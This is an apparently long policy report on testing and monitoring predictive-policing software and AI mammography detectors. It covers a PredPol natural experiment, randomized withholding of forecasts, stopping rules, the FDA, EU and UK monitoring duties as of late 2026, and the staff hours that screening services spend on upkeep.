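*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) used a change in one US agency's PredPol settings as a natural experiment. The unnamed agency serves more than a million people. In November 2019, it added two kinds of burglary to its forecasts, which changed the squares that officers received. PredPol kept calculating squares under the old settings in the background. Jabri could therefore compare crime in the squares that officers received before the change with crime in similar squares that they no longer received afterwards.

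Sending officers the forecast squares reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 squares per shift, roughly 30%. Crime fell by 19% when the count included the eight adjoining squares, so it did not seem to move to neighboring squares. The agency had no records of where patrols went, so the study measures the effect of issuing the forecasts, not of a given amount of patrol.

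These results also help interpret Plainfield's match rate. Jabri's squares averaged only 9.3 serious crimes per 1,000 squares, so about 99% of forecasts would have looked wrong even though issuing them apparently reduced crime. The benefit was small in absolute terms, since with 24 squares per district per shift, the agency prevented about one serious crime per district every 14 shifts.

In the forecast squares, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell while arrests of Black people did not change significantly, so the racial gap widened. There was also some evidence that arrests of Black people rose for traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion. Jabri's working paper covers only one agency and needs repeating elsewhere, but a force that counted only crimes would have missed these changes.

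### Early results and lasting effects

A 2024 review by Youngsub Lee and colleagues, which the National Academies describe, found 161 studies of place-based prediction. Only six were in its top two classes of evidence. Three of those were in the strongest class, which required random assignment, a field test and attention to whether crime moved elsewhere. The 155 studies outside the top two classes tested predictions on past data, so they could not show whether police action reduced crime.

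Of the six studies, the Philadelphia study is among the three strongest and the Shreveport study is in the second class. The Los Angeles trials are not included. Some of the six evaluated broader programmes, including one aimed at traffic crashes, so they provide little evidence about crime-forecasting software. Lee concluded that predictive policing can reduce crime, but that the evidence is not yet strong enough to outweigh the concerns about it.

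Most of the field trials were also short. Each Los Angeles division took part for five to eight months, Shreveport's experiment lasted seven months, and each phase in Philadelphia lasted three. An effect can fade later if offenders adapt, the crime data become distorted, or officers lose interest. HunchLab's developers had heard from another city that officers got bored of visiting the same places, so the Philadelphia software varied its choices slightly, which made it somewhat less accurate.

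Some evaluations cover longer periods. Jabri's records of the forecasts begin in March 2018, more than a year before the period she analysed, so she studied a system already in use. KeyCrime's results in Milan cover three and a half years. A programme in Cardiff, Wales, gave police and the local council anonymous hospital data on where violence occurred, and researchers followed it for more than four years. Monthly hospital admissions for violence fell from 7 to 5 per 100,000 people in Cardiff and rose from 5 to 8 in comparison cities. The programme did not use AI, but it shows that long evaluations are possible.

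Los Angeles, where PredPol's developers had run their trials, had no such evaluation. In 2019, the police department's inspector general reported that problems with the data made it hard to tell whether the software had reduced crime. The department stopped using it in April 2020, and the police chief cited pandemic budget pressure. Continuing to test the software after the trials could have given the city a better basis for that decision.

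### A test that continues while the system is in use

A force can build such a test into its normal operations. The software calculates squares for every district and shift, but a random draw each week decides which districts receive them. The other districts patrol as usual, and the force stores their squares unseen. Crime in the withheld squares shows how accurate the forecasts are when officers do not act on them. The difference in crime between withheld and delivered squares shows the effect of issuing the forecasts. Randomizing by week works better than by shift because a patrol's effect can last into the next shift, and burglary victims often do not know exactly when the crime happened.

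The force should also draw a simple map from the past year's crime counts and score it on the same withheld weeks. This comparison needs no extra patrols. If the simple map captures as much crime as the software, the force has little reason to pay for the software. A large force could also use the simple map to direct patrols in some districts and the software's map in others, to test whether the patrols prevent the same amount of crime.

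Measuring the effect on crime takes much longer. For an 80% chance of detecting a reduction $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,(2-d)}{\lambda\, d^2}$$

squares, where $\lambda$ is the average number of crimes per square per shift without a forecast. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01, close to the rate in Jabri's study, and the force issues or withholds 40 squares a day. If it withholds half of them, detecting a 30% reduction takes about two years. If it withholds only a fifth, it takes about three and a half. Detecting a 10% reduction would take about 20 years even with half withheld, so forces would need to pool their results. Crime also clusters in particular districts and weeks, which lengthens all these times.

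The **main outcome** should be crime that victims report, excluding offences that officers discover themselves. Patrols can still affect how much crime is reported. In Jabri's study, calls about gunshots rose when officers received the squares, perhaps because residents were more willing to call with police nearby or because officers heard the shots. A yearly survey of victims can check for such changes, but it can't compare individual weeks. Hospital records offer another check on serious violence.

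Evaluators can tell whether offenders have moved by checking crime in the surrounding map squares and at similar targets across the city. They also need police vehicle location records to tell an ineffective forecast from one that officers ignored.

The force should record every stop, search and arrest by group, including searches that find nothing, and compare squares whose predictions were delivered to officers with squares whose predictions were withheld. Suppose the withheld squares have 20 arrests of Black residents and 10 of white residents, a ratio of 2. If the delivered squares have 20 and 7, the ratio rises to about 2.9 because there are three fewer arrests of white residents. If they have 29 and 10, the ratio is about the same, but there are nine more arrests of Black residents. Both changes matter, but they call for different responses, so the force should publish the counts as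 well as the ratios.

Finally, the force needs a **rule for ending use**, which it should publish before the test begins. For example:

| Result at the agreed date | Consequence |
|---|---|
| No clear reduction in reported crime after two years | End use |
| The simple map captures as much crime | Replace the software with the map |
| Stops of any group rise beyond the agreed limit | Suspend use and investigate |
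| Officers visit too few of the delivered squares | Correct this within six months or end use |
| Location, stop or crime records are missing | Suspend use until the records are complete |

Under the first rule, a system that reduces crime by 30% would have about a 20% chance of failing the test. A force can lower that risk with a longer test, but residents would then wait longer for a system that does not work to be removed. If managers check the results every month and stop as soon as they look good, chance alone will eventually produce a month in which the system seems to work.

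### Objections to withholding forecasts

Officers in districts where forecasts are withheld still answer calls and patrol as usual, and commanders can override the draw for a specific threat if they record it. Withholding forecasts reduces residents' protection only if forecasts prevent crime, and the test is run because nobody knows whether they do in that city. At the workshop reported in the National Academies' *Moving Forward* (2025), former police chief Philip Lukens suggested weighing the demand for validation against the urgency of public safety. An emergency may justify acting before a test is complete, but it is a poor reason to use a system for years without testing it.

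The delivered forecasts raise a different problem, because residents of those squares may face more stops without having agreed to take part in an experiment. A force cannot ask everyone on a street for consent, but it can seek public approval beforehand, limit the response to visible patrol, and forbid officers to treat presence in a square as a reason for suspicion. The law professor Andrew Ferguson argues that forecasts of high-crime areas should not count towards the legal grounds for a stop. These safeguards reduce the harm but do not remove it, so exceeding the limit on stops should be grounds for suspending the system before the test ends.

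Defenders of prediction also say that police have always guessed where crime will occur, often with less data and no record of their reasons. Ratcliffe argues that prediction should be compared with what police already do, not with an absence of policing. The districts where forecasts are withheld provide this comparison. But residents may care about more than a fall in crime. The economist Jens Ludwig told the workshop that evaluations should include other outcomes, such as what communities think of the police. The money might also achieve more elsewhere. Plainfield paid $20,500 for its first year of forecasts, and one of its police captains said the money could have gone to a mentoring programme for young people.

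Testing is hardest for small towns because they have too few crimes for a test of their own. PredPol warned Elgin that its software might not be very effective in places with little crime. Several towns can share one test if they use the same software, squares and rules for recording crime. A town that cannot join a shared test can at least check, before it signs a contract, whether the software's past forecasts were more accurate than a map of the town's own crime records.

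## Who must monitor, under what law and at what cost

Someone has to carry out the checks described so far and have the authority to switch a system off, though these need not be the same person. The law in the United States, the European Union and Britain gives manufacturers of cancer detectors most of the duty to monitor them, although hospitals hold most of the evidence. Often nobody has a legal duty to monitor crime forecasts.

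### Gaps between organisations

An equipment supplier can change how a mammogram looks without telling the company whose AI reads it. In Aberdeen, such a change tripled Mia's recall rate. Each organisation involved with a detector has only part of the information needed to notice such a problem.

| Organisation | What it knows | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | How the detector works and which images trained it | Later diagnoses; notice of scanner updates |
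| Scanner supplier | What each update does to the image | A list of the AI products that read its images |
| Hospital | Its patients, its machines and, eventually, the diagnoses | Access to the model; results from other hospitals |
| Regulator | Test results from before the sale; reported incidents | Routine data on accuracy |

Many hospitals also use a platform, which is software that passes images to several companies' AI products. The Royal College of Radiologists says the platform's supplier, rather than the AI developer, may hold the logs and performance reports. It advises hospitals to ask who produces the monitoring data when several suppliers are involved. A product can also change owners, as Mia did when DeepHealth bought it from Kheiron after the first Aberdeen study, so a hospital's contract should bind any company that takes over the product.

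Even within one department, a problem can go unreported because no one takes responsibility for it. In a hypothetical case from the College, an AI tool moves abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list, but it is not approved for use on children. A radiographer notices an abnormality on a child's scan and says nothing, assuming that the tool will flag it. The child has a brain bleed, and the report arrives hours late.

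Marcus Schabacker, who heads the US patient-safety organisation ECRI, urges hospitals to decide who has the authority to act before they introduce a tool. Doing so can prevent some of these failures. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) divides that authority into three decisions: overriding a single result, suspending the system across a unit, and putting it back into use. The third is easy to forget, but if nobody is assigned to it, a manager facing a growing backlog may restart a detector that nobody has retested.

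### Change control plans in the United States

A US manufacturer must usually apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer make specified changes without a new application, because the FDA has reviewed them in advance. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and they are optional.

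The FDA recommends that a predetermined change control plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. This recommendation appears in both the December 2024 guidance and the current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

Suppose a developer expects a mammography machine to receive new software. The guidance lists support for new makes, models or versions of an imaging system among the changes that may suit a plan. In the description, the developer would name the machine and version, explain the reason for the change and state the accuracy the detector must reach. The developer would also say whether people or software will install the change, how often changes will occur, and whether every hospital will get the same one. To set different thresholds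 at different hospitals, the developer would have to explain which local conditions justify them.

The protocol has four components:

- Data management covers how the developer will collect and label new images, and how it will keep the test images away from the people developing the model.
- Retraining covers which parts of the model may change and what triggers the work, such as a certain amount of new data or evidence of drift.
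- Performance evaluation covers the tests and pass marks. The developer compares the new version with both the original and the most recent one, which makes it harder for a series of small declines to go unnoticed.
- Update procedures cover how the developer will install the change, tell users about any difference in performance, and monitor the device afterwards.

The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change, then of all the changes together. In the plan, the developer should commit to recording the failure and not making the change if a change fails its test and the developer cannot fix the cause.

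A manufacturer may propose an approach that differs from the recommended contents, but once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer has to follow it. Departing from it would generally make the product illegal to sell, and the FDA could seize the product or seek a court order.

A plan therefore makes repairs faster, but only for changes that the developer foresaw. It does not require the scanner supplier to announce an update or the hospital to look for a fall in accuracy. The FDA recommends that the product's labelling mention the plan and that public documents summarise the planned changes, the tests and the required performance. A hospital can check whether these cover its own machines before signing a contract.

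### American work on real-world performance

US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. This rule does little to reveal falling accuracy, because a missed cancer rarely looks like a device failure when it happens. No general federal rule specifies how a hospital should measure a detector's accuracy after installation.

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked how hospitals and manufacturers measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices, detect drift and decide when to investigate further. The FDA states that the request is neither guidance nor a proposed change of policy. The American Hospital Association replied on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025). According to the trade magazine 24x7, the association wants monitoring to focus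 on higher-risk devices and wants the FDA to address hospitals' shortages of infrastructure and resources.

In January 2025, the FDA also published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months. In November, Schabacker said that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in use. He was looking for hospitals to take part but gave no timetable. ECRI has also expanded its device-problem reporting network to include AI.

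Monitoring could soon matter more for generative AI, which produces new text or images. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before these devices go on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Hospitals without the staff to monitor would struggle to do their share.

### European duties and their new dates

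The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its life. They must keep a written surveillance plan and report serious incidents and any significant rise in less serious ones. For most diagnostic software, they must also update a safety report every year or every two years.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Developers will need a monitoring system, which they can combine with the one that device law requires. Hospitals will have to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it operates. If it may be dangerous, they will have to suspend its use and tell the developer.

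None of these high-risk duties applied at the end of 2026. A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as certain police systems, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. However, the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to remove medical devices from the direct scope of most of these duties, so hospitals may not be covered even after the 2028 date.

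The Act's minimum retention period for logs is also too short for cancer screening. Hospitals must keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months, but tracing interval cancers requires records from at least one full screening round.

### British rules and the Royal College's four steps

In Great Britain, too, manufacturers must monitor their devices after sale. Radiation safety law requires hospitals to keep a register of software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. The register lists the company, the product, the current version, and the years when the hospital installed the product and that version. An NHS safety standard also requires hospitals to check that the supplier has a suitable surveillance system.

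The Royal College's guidance is professional advice. Its first step is to build the register, which it suggests extending to AI for other kinds of image. The second step is to decide what to monitor under three headings: people (whether staff use the AI as intended), process (whether the AI receives every relevant image and returns results promptly) and product (whether the AI's findings are right).

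The third step is to collect data. The College recommends that hospitals audit the AI's results against diagnoses, get reports on processing times and failures from the supplier, and track whether the AI changes the number of follow-up scans and referrals. The fourth is to act when something goes wrong. Staff should report incidents to the hospital and the MHRA themselves, whether or not the supplier is involved, and share the findings with other hospitals that use the product. One named person should be responsible for all this and report regularly to the department's clinical director.

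The College leaves sample sizes and alarm limits to each department, so two hospitals could both follow the guidance yet have very different chances of noticing a decline. It also suggests that departments without automated tools can get equivalent assurance from a smaller manual review. That is doubtful for breast screening, where missed cancers are so rare that a small review would probably find none.

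The table sets out the position at the end of 2026.

| | Manufacturer must | Hospital must | Advice, or not yet in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Seek approval for significant changes or follow an authorised plan; report serious incidents | Report deaths and serious injuries | Recommended contents of a plan; draft guidance on managing AI devices |
| European Union | Monitor performance throughout the device's life; report serious incidents | No general EU duty to measure accuracy | The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems |
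| Great Britain | Monitor the device after sale; report serious incidents | Keep a software register; check the supplier's surveillance | The Royal College's four steps |

### Weaker duties for police forces

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. An EU police force would almost certainly break this rule if it scored people with Montana and colleagues' simplest model, which used six facts such as sex, race and family poverty.

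The ban still allows police to use AI to support a human judgement about someone's involvement in a crime if that judgement already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. KeyCrime would probably qualify because it starts from robberies that have happened and evidence about who committed them. Systems that combine profiling with other evidence are generally legal but high-risk, so the duties to monitor them begin in December 2027. Police will register these systems in a non-public part of the EU's database.

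The ban does not normally cover forecasts of where crime will happen, and the Act's list of high-risk police uses does not name them. A police force could therefore run a purely geographical forecast without any duty under the Act to monitor its accuracy, although feedback loops are best documented in such systems.

Britain has no similar ban. In August 2025, the government announced plans to build, by 2030, an AI map of England and Wales that would predict where crime is likely. National police principles for using AI are only advisory, but general law still applies, including data protection law and the duty of public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached that equality duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The case concerned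 a different technology, but a force that never tested its crime forecasts for bias could face the same argument.

In the United States, a 2025 White House memorandum requires federal agencies to monitor AI that has a major effect on people's rights or safety. It does not bind local police, who do most patrolling. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020, and New Orleans and Oakland soon did the same. In other cities, the council must approve surveillance technology and receive regular reports on it. State legislatures have paid more attention to facial recognition than to crime forecasts.

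A company that sells a cancer detector must show a regulator or an approved body that the detector works, monitor it after sale and report serious harm. A company that sells a crime forecast to an American town usually has none of these duties. At the workshop reported by the National Academies, Jens Ludwig and David Weisburd called for an agency like the FDA to evaluate such products. Andrea Headley, another speaker, said that people have no legal way to correct a forecast's errors or challenge its findings.

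Such an agency would take years to create. In the meantime, contracts and grant conditions could include other suggestions from the workshop. Jim Bueermann proposed that each force employ someone to ask whether its practices are effective, fair or harmful, like the internal monitors in fire departments. He also suggested that the federal government write model data agreements, because police chiefs often lack the expertise to judge a technical contract. Andrew Ferguson suggested that federal grants require plans for evaluation and auditing. A grant condition could be the fastest of these because it needs no new regulator, and it would reach small forces that buy their software with federal money.

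### How many hospitals check their AI

In a 2023 survey of US hospitals, which Nong and colleagues analysed in *Health Affairs* in 2025, about 65% of hospitals used AI or other predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias.

Most of the models in these figures used medical records to predict such things as which inpatients would get worse, so the figures do not show how many hospitals monitor a cancer detector. A hospital that tested a model once before installing it could count as having tested it, so the share that keeps checking accuracy year after year is probably lower. Practice may have improved since 2023. In Britain, the Royal College's register of AI products relies on voluntary reports from departments, so it cannot provide a reliable national figure.

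### The work for one screening service

Few costs have been published for monitoring a mammography detector, so the table gives estimated hours of work for the service in the earlier examples, which screens 10,000 women a year. The estimates rest on an assumed time for each task and an assumed reading speed of 50 examinations an hour.

| Task | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Daily checks, including the control charts | 10 minutes on 250 days | 42 |
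| Monthly reviews | 4 hours each | 48 |
| Second look at 1 in 20 unflagged examinations | About 470 readings | 9 |
| Matching records to the cancer registry; annual report | 5 working days | 40 |
| Retests after scanner or AI updates | 2 a year, 30 hours each | 60 |
| Investigating alarms | 2 a year, 8 hours each | 16 |
| Spare readers during a suspension | 4 weeks every second year, with a month's earlier cases reread | 15 |
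| Training and meetings | | 20 |
| **Total** | | **250** |

The University of Glasgow's *Can AI support breast cancer screening?* reports from the later Aberdeen trial that the main way of using Mia would cut reading work by up to 31%. At 31%, with two readings per woman, the service would do 6,200 fewer readings a year, saving 124 hours. On these assumptions, it would spend twice as many hours on upkeep as it saved on reading.

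Larger services do better because most of the upkeep takes about the same time however many women attend. For a service that screens $n$ women a year, the net saving in hours is roughly

$$0.0124\,n - (226 + 0.0025\,n)$$

where 0.0124 is the reading time saved per woman, 226 is the fixed upkeep, and 0.0025 is the upkeep that grows with each woman screened. The two sides balance at about 23,000 women a year. The Aberdeen service, with roughly 18,600, would lose about 40 hours a year, while a service with 50,000 would gain about 270.

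These figures are rough. The break-even point would fall to about 11,000 women if radiologists read half as fast as assumed, or if several services shared the fixed work so that each did half as much. The estimate leaves out the licence fee, the cost of connecting the software, and the work of setting up the system.

The 15 hours for spare readers are only part of the problem, because readers also need enough cases to stay in practice. Britain's breast screening programme expects each of them to read at least 5,000 a year. Cutting 6,200 readings removes more than one reader's minimum caseload, so the reader needed during a suspension may have left or fallen out of practice. A service could arrange in advance for a neighbouring one to help, but a fault in a shared AI product could affect both at once.

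### Whether upkeep cancels the savings

Supporters of AI can reply that radiologists' hours matter more than other staff's, because radiologists are scarce and analysts and physicists could do much of the monitoring. If radiologists did the extra reading and a third of the other tasks, they would spend about 100 hours a year on upkeep and save 124, so even the small service would gain about 24 hours of their time. AI can also find more cancers, a benefit that an estimate of hours leaves out. In Aberdeen, Mia raised detections by 10.4%. Screening programmes also already pay to test their human readers, so some quality control is a normal cost of screening.

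The 31% is an upper figure from one service and is based partly on simulated ways of working. The savings begin when a human reader stops reading, but the consequences of a fault appear later and without warning. Hospitals tend to cut monitoring first when money is short, because nothing visible happens when they stop. The Royal College asks departments to keep monitoring in proportion to the risk so that it does not "negate productivity gains". That is sensible for a low-risk tool, but when a detector has replaced a reader, cutting the checks would hide missed cancers and make the savings look larger.

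Judged by hours alone, the critics are probably right about small independent services, and the supporters about large or pooled ones. A small service that wants AI should therefore justify it by the extra cancers it expects to find, or share the monitoring with others. A British trial of several AI products, planned to include 660,000 women, may provide better figures. The UK's National Screening Committee does not yet recommend AI for breast screening because it considers the evidence insufficient. If the trial recorded the hours each centre spent on recalibration, retests and investigations, the committee could compare the time spent on upkeep with the reading time saved.
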